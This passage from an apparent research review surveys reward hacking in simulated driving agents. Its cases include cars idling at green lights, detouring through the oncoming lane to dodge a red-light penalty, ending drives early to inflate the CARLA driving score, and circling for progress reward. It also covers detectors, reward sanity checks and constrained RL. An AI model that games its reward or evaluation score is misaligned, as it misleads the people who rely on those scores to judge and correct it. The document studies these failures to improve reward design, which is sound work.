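On the merge task, the two detectors that average over the drive did little better than guessing. The range detector did better, possibly because a blocking car departs from the trusted policy most at a few moments near the end of the ramp. On the bottleneck task, the averaging detectors did better than the range detector, so a designer who did not know the fault in advance would not know which detector to trust. All the detectors are also limited because differences in actions do not reliably indicate differences in outcomes.

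The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The merge percentages are consistent with only one split of the 23 policies, 16 of one kind and 7 of the other, which gives 112 pairs to rank. Random ranking would reach 71.4% about 6% of the time, and that score was the best of three attempts. The bottleneck figures are consistent with a split of 9 and 3, which gives 27 pairs. The best detectors ranked 24 of these correctly, and random ranking would do as well about 3% of the time. Each policy in the group of three appears in a third of the pairs, so classifying one of them differently could change the result greatly.

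### Newer detectors

In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues ran a larger test on the merge task. They divided each training run into ten segments and counted a segment as reward hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference policy. They then checked how well the policy's distance from the reference policy identified those segments. The AUROC was 98% when they measured distance by comparing actions and 100% when they compared occupancy measures (the discounted share of time each policy spends in each situation).

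The gap between 98% and Polynomaly's 53% to 71% probably comes more from the choice of policies than from the quality of the detector. Laidlaw and colleagues started training from a copy of the reference policy, and in many runs a penalty kept the agent close to it, so well-behaved policies stayed similar to the reference. Polynomaly's trusted policy is one of many trained networks, and another acceptable network may drive quite differently. A detector that works when a known policy has drifted may therefore do much worse on a policy of unknown origin. Action comparison was also less accurate in Laidlaw and colleagues' other tasks, scoring 79% for blood-sugar control.

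Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six detectors together on 15 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots but no driving. They checked the results against 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. Of the episodes that the system flagged, 78.4% were reward hacking, and it caught 81.7% of all the hacking. One detector learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags unusual ones, much as Polynomaly's detectors look for unusual actions. Two others compare the proxy reward with the true objective, so they work only when that objective can be measured.

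Most recent detection work concerns language models. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests language models as detectors. The best reached an AUROC of 96.2%, while the weakest reached 81.7% and wrongly flagged 35.3% of honest cases at the standard threshold. According to the paper, combining data from several sources can inflate such scores, because a detector may get credit for telling an easy case in one source from an easy case in another. The results may also not transfer to driving, because a merge policy leaves a record of positions and accelerations instead of text.

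Better labels for when reward hacking starts would be easier to borrow from existing work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the first training step at which two measures both pass a threshold: the gap between the faulty and the clean reward, and the share of high-scoring answers that use the known shortcut. It tries 12 pairs of thresholds, and five of the researchers checked the result without knowing which answer to expect. On the merge task, the equivalent measures would be the gap between the two rewards and the share of drives in which a car stops on the ramp for good.

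## What unsafe shortcuts do agents find in city driving simulators?

A reward for city driving has to cover much more than the merge task's reward, including traffic lights, lanes, turns, pedestrians and a destination. Each added term can introduce an error. In the best-documented cases, cars collect reward by standing still, evade a penalty, or break a rule that the reward leaves out. Most of these cases come from CARLA, where tests use fixed routes with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

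### Waiting at green lights

Roach, a driving agent from 2021, was the first to learn planning in CARLA with PPO. Its reward adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules compute at every moment. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at each step.

Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach and found that its cars sometimes learned to stay stopped when the light turned green. Lights in CARLA are red for a long time and green only briefly, so a waiting car soon earns the full reward for speed once the light turns red again. It is also much less likely to crash than a car that drives on.

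A speed term of this kind shows why the habit forms. Jaeger and colleagues used the following one when they rebuilt Think2Drive, another CARLA agent:

$$\text{speed reward} = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{target}}|}{7.5}$$

Suppose the target speed is 6 m/s when the road is clear and 0 at a red light, and the light is red for 40 seconds and green for 10. A parked car earns a reward of 1 per step during the red phase and 0.2 during the green, an average of 0.84. A beginner whose speed is typically 1.5 m/s off target earns 0.8 per step and may crash. A perfect driver earns 1. In this invented example, waiting earns more than driving clumsily but less than driving well.

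Jaeger and colleagues show a car waiting at a green light after about 2 million of the 10 million training steps. This behavior later disappeared in many runs, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached a green light. In one example, the car slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s before the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. The policy presumably learned to slow down because doing so raises the chance of meeting the next red light.

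### A reward for finishing the route

Jaeger and colleagues' own agent, CaRL, earns reward only for progress along its route. At each step, the reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car has just covered. Each $p$ is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward while the car breaks a rule it should normally keep. $T$ is a small deduction for the worst infractions.

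On a 1 km route, a car going 36 km/h covers 0.1% of the route in a tenth of a second and earns a reward of 0.1. Exceeding the speed limit by 4 km/h halves this to 0.05, and a forecast that the car will also hit something within a second halves it again to 0.025. The collision penalty lasts for 500 steps, so one close call halves the car's reward for the next 50 seconds. The car earns no reward for driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane.

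A major infraction ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it could still have earned. These infractions include hitting anything, leaving the road, running a red light and passing a stop sign without coming to a full stop. The drive also ends if the car barely moves for more than 90 seconds. $T$ deducts one extra point for a collision or for running a red light. Jaeger and colleagues keep this deduction small because an untrained agent crashes often, and a heavy penalty would teach it not to set off.

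The design follows three principles. First, the total reward is finite. A route is worth at most 100 points, and a car earns none of them while waiting at a green light.

The second principle is that the reward should specify what to achieve and leave the method to the agent. Roach's reward breaks this principle by tying the car to a lane that a route-planning program chooses, along with the places where the car must change lanes. A drive ends if the car strays more than 3.5 m from the chosen lane, so on a multi-lane road the car may have to stop in traffic until a gap opens at the prescribed spot. Roach's cars often failed to stop and collided with vehicles in the next lane. CaRL doesn't follow the principle perfectly either, since one of its soft penalties pulls the car towards the nearest lane centre. Without that penalty, the agent still learned to drive but ignored lane markings.

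The third principle is that the best possible drive under the reward should also be the best under the official test score. The two can still rank imperfect drives differently. A collision halfway along the route ends a CaRL training drive with fewer than 50 points, but in the test the car can continue and can score higher.

### How much the new reward helped

The test score is CARLA's driving score. *SimLingo* (2025) gives the formula for version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's public ranking:

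$$\text{driving score} = \text{percentage of route completed} \times \text{infraction score}$$

The infraction score starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a factor that depends on severity. With a factor of 0.65, a typical value, a car that completes its route with two infractions scores 100 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42.

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, training each version with five random seeds. They also varied the batch size, which is the number of recorded driving steps that PPO averages over in one update. Large batches are useful because they let many simulators run in parallel.

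| Reward | Driving score with batches of 256 | Driving score with batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2 largely because its cars did not drive at all on many routes; green lights had little to do with it. A car standing correctly in its lane earns good position and heading rewards and loses only some of the speed reward. By the end of training, the cars had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth out the random variation that might otherwise push a policy out of a mediocre strategy. Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same amount of driving, so the Roach cars may also have needed more time, although CaRL's cars improved under the same conditions.

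When each reward was trained at its best batch size, the two scored 38 and 34, a difference within the variation between training runs. Increasing the scale of training helped more. CaRL scored 64 with 300 million training steps and batches of 16,384, whereas the same agent had scored 31 with 10 million steps. Jaeger and colleagues did not train Roach's reward for that long, so CaRL's lead over the original Roach, which scored 22, reflects both a better reward and 30 times as much training.

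PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still did better, scoring 73. It drove more slowly than CaRL but completed every route, while CaRL covered 82% of the distance. PDM-Lite also had an advantage no real car would have, because it reads from the simulator which hazard is coming and applies a rule written for that hazard.

### Other rewards for staying put

Rewarding a car for the passage of time can encourage it to wait instead of drive. For example, in their review of CARLA studies, Delavari and colleagues list a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would collect more reliably than a moving one.

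A reward made only of penalties has a similar effect. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier system that was only penalized, for collisions and for leaving the road. A car can avoid both penalties by never moving, as long as other cars react to it. That system learned to drive only because it also copied human drivers and trained in replayed traffic, which doesn't react and so runs into a stationary car.

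CaRL's developers had to add a reward for time when they moved it to nuPlan. Simulations there always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. The agents could gain no more reward after finishing, so they drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. The developers therefore made 60% of the total reward a bonus for surviving each step, which a car could collect in full by standing safely still for the whole 15 seconds. The risk that agents learn to stand still is smaller in nuPlan than it would be in CARLA, because each nuPlan simulation starts with the car already moving at the speed of the recorded human driver.

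The developers also tried a version of the reward with separate terms for comfort, speed and distance from other cars, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. This version raised the nuPlan score by about 2.5 points, but it led to worse driving in CARLA because agents got stuck in a strategy of not moving.

A designer can also penalise waiting directly. *D'BEAST* (2026) uses a CARLA reward that gives a car one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.1 at every decision, plus another 0.4 if the car is stopped unnecessarily. At five decisions a second, a car that waits needlessly loses 2.5 points a second. But distinguishing needless stops from necessary ones again requires a rule about how to drive. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) avoids that distinction by penalising any difference from a fixed target speed, alongside penalties for distance from the path, wrong lanes and collisions, among others.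 The speed penalty applies even when the car is stopped at a red light, so it favours driving on when the car ought to stop.

### Going in circles

A moving car can also collect reward without getting anywhere. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which an agent earns reward for progress, circles back and earns it again. In the best-known example, which Dharna and colleagues recount, an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, hitting the targets, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

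Points for hitting targets would have been fairly harmless if the targets had not come back.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related problem in highway driving. Researchers trained simulated cars to make driving difficult for another car. At first they gave a high reward for speed, and the cars accelerated constantly until they crashed. After the researchers lowered that reward, the cars learned to change lanes to survive longer, but they switched endlessly between two or three lanes whenever the neighbouring lanes were empty. The researchers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane and tuned its size until the cars behaved reasonably.

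Reward functions for city driving can rule out circling more directly. In CaRL, an agent can earn at most 100 points per route. *Dreaming Across Towns* counts progress along a fixed path and subtracts it when the car goes backwards, so driving in a loop adds nothing to the reward.

### Around the red line

In Tartu's training simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that leads into the junction. A car loses reward if any part of it touches the line while the light is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can use that lane to enter the junction without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues saw one of their two models do this in CARLA.

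The reward formula may explain why cars take the detour. At the weights used for testing, a car loses 1 point for crossing the line on red. Waiting 10 seconds carries no direct penalty, but the car misses about two waypoints, worth 0.5 points in total. A car facing the wrong way in a lane loses about 0.025 points every tenth of a second, assuming that the program compares its heading with that of the oncoming lane. One second on the wrong side therefore loses it about 0.25 points, half as much as the wait. In training, half the cars had a heading weight no more than a tenth of the maximum used in testing, so the detour carried almost no penalty for them.

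The calculation leaves out the risk of a head-on crash, which reduces the reward by at least a full point at these weights. But the oncoming drivers in self-play often brake for a car in their way, which real drivers might not do.

Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. The simulator would have to record when each car entered, because otherwise the penalty would also apply to a car that entered legally just before the light changed.

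Agents do not always exploit a gap in a penalty. Gigaflow almost never ran a red light in the same tests, even though its traffic lights and reward were very similar, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell.

### Reward hacking or a difference in rules?

Sisask and colleagues attributed 16% of the red-light violations, about 18 of the 110, to reward hacking, and the detour explains only these. The others counted as violations because CARLA's stricter rule requires a car to have fully entered the junction before the light turns red.

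The two groups of violations can be told apart by the cars' paths but not by reward alone, because neither lowered the cars' reward in training. A car that takes the detour leaves its lane to avoid the stop line, while a car counted as a violator under CARLA's stricter definition drives straight ahead as it would have done anyway. A researcher could also score the same drives by a third rule, which penalises any car that passes the stop line's position on red, on either side of the road. The detours would be penalised under that rule, but the cars that had already passed the line would not.

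Without such a check, a reader of CARLA's violation counts would overestimate this reward hacking about sixfold. The estimate is rough because it comes from people watching recordings of one trained model, and with 110 cases the share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 24%.

The two problems also need different solutions. Extending the penalty to the whole road would remove the incentive for the detours but leave most of the violations. The developers would have to either train with CARLA's definition to remove those or accept that the benchmark applies a rule they did not train for.

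The difference in definitions also lowers the model's overall score. On CARLA's older test routes, the model completed 84% of the distance but had a driving score of only 29, and red-light violations were its most frequent infraction. The score therefore makes its driving look worse than it was by the rules it had learned, but the model also made real errors, including wrong turns and collisions.

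Blame is also disputed in one of CaRL's two most common failures in CARLA, in which another car runs a red light and hits CaRL's car from behind. CARLA counts being rear-ended as the tested car's fault. The other common failure, missing a highway exit, is clearly the agent's fault.

### Stopping early to protect the score

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) showed that an agent could get a higher CARLA driving score under Leaderboard 2.0 by ending a drive early. Each extra kilometre adds to the completed distance, but each infraction multiplies the whole score by a factor below 1. On a long route, infractions eventually lower the score more than the extra distance raises it.

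An estimate by Jaeger and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They considered a car that faces 90 hazards on a route of about 10 km, handles each one correctly 84% of the time, and loses a factor of 0.65 for each failure. If it completes the route, its average score is only 0.6. On the same assumptions, a car that stopped for good after 17 hazards would average

$$100 \times \frac{17}{90} \times (0.84 + 0.16 \times 0.65)^{17} \approx 7$$

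or about twelve times as much for doing less than a fifth of the job. In practice, the people who enter a competition could build in such a stop, without any learning by the agent. An agent trained directly on this score could also learn it.

Zimmerlin and colleagues list official results from 2024 in which the best entry scored 6.9 and completed 18% of the distance. With completion this low, a ranking by driving score could not show which entry would do best over a whole route. Low completion does not prove that any team stopped its car deliberately, since a car can also get stuck or lost.

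Leaderboard 2.1 has since changed the penalty to encourage full routes, as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains. *Safety2Drive* (2025) gives a formula that has this effect:

$$\text{infraction score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{sum of (severity} \times \text{number of infractions)}}$$

Hitting another vehicle has a severity of 0.7. If every failure in the example were such a collision, a car that drove the full route would have about 14 collisions and score about 9, while one that stopped after 17 hazards would have about three and score 6.5. Under this formula, a car with a steady rate of infractions always gains by driving further. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses another remedy for long routes, a normalised driving score that does not fall as such a car completes more of the route.

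### Stop signs and crosswalks

The Tartu cars also ignored stop signs, because their reward has no term for them. The map of Tartu uses the same symbol for stop signs and yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there. Sisask and colleagues therefore treated both as yield signs, where a car should stop only if it has to let someone through.

They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

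| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was present, or none that the car had to deal with | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car did not stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

In the first two groups, the cars mostly did what their designers had asked for, and CARLA applied a rule that was not part of their training. The third group, about 16 cases, is more serious because a car should have given way under either rule. Two of the model's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA happened when it failed to yield at a four-way stop.

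A reward for obeying stop signs is easy to write if the map identifies them. Under CaRL's reward, the drive ends when a car passes a stop sign without stopping. Yielding is harder to define, because it depends on who arrives when and how fast. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to check automatically whether a car yielded, and suggest learning this from human driving instead.

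Sisask and colleagues tested how a driving policy with no specific reward for yielding to pedestrians behaved at crosswalks. They set up 64 situations in which a pedestrian stood waiting to cross, and the policy stopped in 39% of them. They then had the pedestrians walk across without regard for the car. The policy stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14% of those cases, drove across ahead of the pedestrian in 15%, and passed behind the pedestrian in the remaining 71%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, but a person on a real crosswalk might be alarmed by a car passing close behind them.

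The cars learned other traffic rules much more reliably. In 127 of 128 tests that started them in the wrong lane for a turn, they moved to the correct lane first. No reward term requires this, but turning from the wrong lane means cutting across other traffic, so the collision penalty probably taught much of the rule. Stopping at an empty junction doesn't prevent a collision and earned no reward, so the cars had no incentive to learn it.

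### Simulated drivers that stall

The same problem can affect the simulated drivers that surround a car in a test. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built drivers whose style an engineer can adjust, for example to keep a greater distance. Their model learns from recorded human driving, not by trial and error. It scores each recorded driver on safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, and learns how high- and low-scoring drivers behave. The engineer can then adjust the style by requesting a higher score on one of the four.

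The speed score penalizes fast driving, so a higher score means slower driving. It has no term for making progress, so standing still earns the highest score. When Lu and colleagues requested a higher speed score from an early version of the model, 76% of the vehicles stalled, moving less than 10 cm per step. The average speed fell to 61% of the average in the recordings. Judged by the score alone, this version responded to the request about six times as strongly as the final model did.

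The final model slowed its vehicles less. They kept about 95% of the recorded speed, and the share that stalled rose by only 2.1 percentage points. With a much stronger request, they kept 89% of the recorded speed and the share that stalled rose by 4.6 points, so the tendency had weakened but not disappeared.

Lu and colleagues call the early result reward hacking. The term fits the outcome, although the model was not searching for the highest score as a PPO agent does. The result could also mislead an engineer who uses the drivers to test a self-driving car. The supposedly calm drivers would really be parked, so the car under test would face little of the traffic the engineer meant to create. Lu and colleagues therefore report the share of vehicles that stall, the share that leave the road and the average speed alongside each score.

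## Can a faulty driving reward be found before training?

A designer can predict some of these shortcuts from the reward formula alone. For example, the arithmetic for the car that waits at a green light doesn't require a trained agent. Knox and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into eight sanity checks and applied them to published driving rewards. Most of the rewards failed each of the first three checks, and every reward they could test with the third check failed it.

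### The eight checks

| Check | What the designer looks for | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Extra reward for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same | A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver |
| 2. Preference order | Two drives that people and the reward rank differently | Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked |
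| 3. Risk tolerance | The collision risk at which driving and parking earn the same | Driving still pays with a crash every kilometre |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns more than the same drive without it | A car circles back to earn reward for progress twice |
| 5. Missing attributes | Results that matter but have no term | Nothing measures passengers' comfort, so the car brakes and accelerates sharply |
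| 6. Redundant attributes | One result counted twice | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car |
| 7. Trial and error | A formula tuned until one particular agent drove well | The designer adjusts weights after short training runs, then trains the final car for much longer |
| 8. Incomplete description | A missing formula, discount factor, time step or rule for ending a drive | A penalty of 0.1 per step costs 1 point a second with steps of 0.1 seconds, but 0.05 with steps of 2 seconds |

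A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. Checks 2 and 3 can be done mostly by hand. Check 4 usually comes after training, because it starts from behaviour that a policy has shown. The designer compares the estimated total reward for the bad drive with that for the same drive without the bad behaviour. This comparison exposes the fault on the merge task, because the blocked ramp gives the higher average speed, but someone must first see the policy block the ramp or think of that possibility.

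### What the survey found

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. Four of the ten date from 2017 and 2018: the paper that introduced CARLA, CIRL (which combines imitation with reinforcement learning), Isele and colleagues' study of junctions with blocked views, and Jaritz and colleagues' study of a racing game. Another four, from 2019, are LeTS-Drive, which steers a car through crowds, and papers by Chen, Huegle and Min, each with colleagues. The last two, from 2020, are one by Toromanoff and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues.

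Of the 19 rewards, 13 clearly included shaping, which is extra reward meant to speed up learning, and two more arguably did. Eight of the 13 were among the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely. None of those eight publications separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee that it was harmless. Only the racing study discussed a bad effect of shaping. Its reward held the cars to the middle of the track, so they missed the best line.

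All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards used trial and error: they trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the formula until they were satisfied. The survey found no spectacular loopholes, perhaps because the designers had already tuned them away. But such tuning only covers agents like the ones the designers watched, so a reward adjusted on small networks may fail with larger ones, as the merge task's reward did. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a separate shaping term, or when watching an agent changes the designer's view of what good driving is.

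Only one of the ten publications, CIRL, fully described the reward, the discount factor, the time step and the rules for ending a drive.

### A crash compared with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that people would rather leave the car parked than send it on a drive that was certain to end in a collision. They estimated the total undiscounted reward for each case, and for a complete trip, under nine of the ten reward functions. They left out Huegle and colleagues' reward function because collisions appear to be impossible in that task.

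| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Jaritz (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Chen | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Min | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Toromanoff | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Isele | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −516, which leaves out the car's speed. The value above follows their stated formula and agrees with their final result.)

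Seven of the nine rewards score the crash higher than parking. Many of the trip lengths are assumptions, but these often make little difference to the ranking. Under the CARLA paper's reward, a car earns 1 point per metre, while total damage subtracts 0.00002 points and swerving fully into the other lane subtracts 2. After a few metres, the car has earned more points than it would lose in a crash. The racing game should not be judged by the safety standards of real roads.

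Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when a road is blocked, penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Chen and colleagues' reward, for example, subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so a car stuck behind an obstacle loses more by waiting for 11 seconds than by driving into it.

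### How much risk a reward allows

The third check measures how likely a collision can be before parking becomes the better choice. Suppose that a completed trip earns 100 points, a trip that ends in a collision earns −100, and staying parked earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of completing the trip, driving and parking are worth the same when

$$0 = p \times 100 + (1-p) \times (-100)$$

which gives $p = 0.5$. The reward therefore favours driving up to a 50% chance of a collision. A car at a busy junction that would otherwise run out of time and earn nothing gains by taking any gap with better than even odds.

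Knox and colleagues convert this probability into a distance:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a trip in km}$$

The fraction is the number of completed trips for each crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip that ends in the crash. With 10 km trips, the example allows one collision every 15 km.

The same method gives a result for the two published rewards that passed the second check. For Isele and colleagues' reward,

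$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.835$$

so driving pays even if the car crashes on 16.5% of its trips. Each trip is a junction crossing of about 20 m, which works out at one collision per 0.11 km. LeTS-Drive's reward is the strictest of the nine. It requires the car to complete about 96% of its trips, which are about 40 m long, and so allows one collision per 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that, which implies about 2,000 km per collision. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies their risk by 37, so sober drivers of the same age would travel about 75,000 km per collision. The collision penalty in the example above would need to be about 750,000 points instead of 100 to require that level of safety on 10 km trips.

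The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and a junction is the riskiest part of a trip, so comparing by distance makes these rewards look worse than they are. These two biases are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. However, the check does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because an agent still gains by avoiding a collision when doing so loses it no other reward, and the risk it takes depends on what other rewards are available. CaRL's reward also fails the second check, giving about 49 points for a crash halfway and 0 for parking, yet its cars drove fairly well.

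Designers may keep the penalty low on purpose, as CaRL's designers did, so that untrained agents do not learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues argue that training can instead start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The penalty can also start small and rise to its true value as the agent improves.

The true value of a driving outcome is hard to determine. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money to avoid inventing weights for collisions, fuel and delay. Governments already publish a figure for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Other outcomes are harder to value in money. For example, if progress is measured as the share of the route covered, a car that always drops its passenger off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would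 prefer the second.

### When extra reward changes the best behaviour

Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose that arrival is worth 100 points and the designer adds 0.1 points for every metre driven. A car that keeps circling a block with a 400 m perimeter earns 40 points per lap. After three laps it has earned more than the arrival bonus, and it can keep earning until the drive ends.

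Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{\text{next}}) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the example, the potential could be −0.1 times the distance to the destination in metres. Ignoring the discount, the car gains 0.1 points for every metre closer and loses 0.1 for every metre further away, so a lap around the block adds nothing.

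In the general proof, the discounted rewards are added up, and each potential after the first cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In a drive that never ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. All drives from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so their order cannot change. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for every pair of behaviours, good or bad, provided that they share the same distribution of starting states. If a drive ends, its last potential is left over, so the designer has to set it to zero for every kind of ending, including a crash.

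The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the added term, so average speed would remain just as bad a reward for the merge task, although the cars might learn to block the ramp sooner.

### From manual to automatic checks

Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, and object that people have to do these by hand. They consider it impractical, in a domain as complex as driving, to check whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour. They call for automatic validation and propose starting from programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

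The objection applies most to the search for loopholes and missing attributes, where a designer has to imagine what could go wrong. It applies less to the second and third checks, which took only a few lines of arithmetic for each of nine rewards. But those checks still required Knox and colleagues to guess many speeds and distances, and a person still has to judge which drive is better.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced, automates the comparison but still relies on human judgement. A person ranks some drives, and a program calculates how well the reward's ranking agrees:

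$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In one driving example, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that risk would reverse this ranking. These four options form six pairs, and the person's ranking matches the reward's on five of them. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

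Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 practitioners on a small task unrelated to driving. Their success rate in picking rewards that led to good policies rose by 41% when they had access to it. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners used the measure to tune rewards. Their final rewards led to higher success rates, and they reported 30% less mental workload, but they still went through 40 rounds of changes.

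*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that uses a language model for more of the reward design. The model first proposes measurable features of a drive. It then compares pairs of imagined drives, each described only by its totals on those features, and a program finds feature weights that fit the comparisons. No simulator has to run until the reward is finished.

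EARS was tested on Flow's highway task with two target rewards. When the target was average speed alone, a language model that simply wrote a reward from a description scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the coefficient. When the target also included safe distances between cars, the model scored only 0.17 to 0.27. EARS did no better from the same descriptions, scoring about 0 and 0.20.

The high scores don't show that the reward is sound either. Average speed is essentially the reward that taught cars to block the ramp, so the language model had accurately written the faulty reward it was asked for. A measure of agreement can show whether a reward matches what somebody asked for, but it can reveal a blocked ramp only if the drives compared include one where the ramp is blocked.

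### A limit instead of a penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning spares the designer the choice of a collision penalty. Safety becomes a separate quantity, the cost, and the designer sets a limit for it. The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest return $J_R$ among those whose expected cost $J_C$ stays within the limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

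Most methods handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty weight that the program adjusts during training. The agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

and after each round the program updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose that the limit is 0.01 collisions per drive, the cars currently have 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 10. The weight then rises by 0.4, and it keeps rising until the collisions come down to the limit. Below the limit it falls again, which leaves the agent freer to pursue its reward.

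*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) makes the limits easy to interpret by giving each drive a cost of 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it does not, so the limit is the share of drives that may break the rule. *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to lane keeping, with separate multipliers for lane and collision costs, and reports tests in simulation and in the real world.

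In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested traffic rules as constraints in CARLA. They wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express conditions over time, such as staying stopped at a red light until it turns green. A monitor program checks each drive and adds a cost when the car breaks a rule. The researchers trained every method three times.

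| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% |
| PPO with an ordinary constraint | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.7% |
| PPO with logic rules, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% |
| PPO with logic rules, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% |

The strict version had a collision rate 45% lower than plain PPO, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. The spreads overlap heavily, and none of the cars could really drive, probably because they trained for only 100,000 steps, a hundredth as many as in CaRL's shorter runs. The strict version's average cost was 0.25, far above its limit of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues cite another method's 164 collisions as a sign of reckless driving, but their own strict version had 154 and plain PPO had 8. When they removed the rule against collisions, the collision rate was 0.159, so it is unclear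 which rules made the difference, if any did.

Even a constraint that works perfectly depends on its cost formula. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that the cost may omit a hazard, and that a limit on expected cost restricts only the average. If one drive in a hundred took place in fog, a policy that crashed once on every foggy drive and never otherwise would meet a limit of 0.01 collisions per drive. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) objects more broadly that keeping a cost below a threshold ignores the rest of the driving situation.

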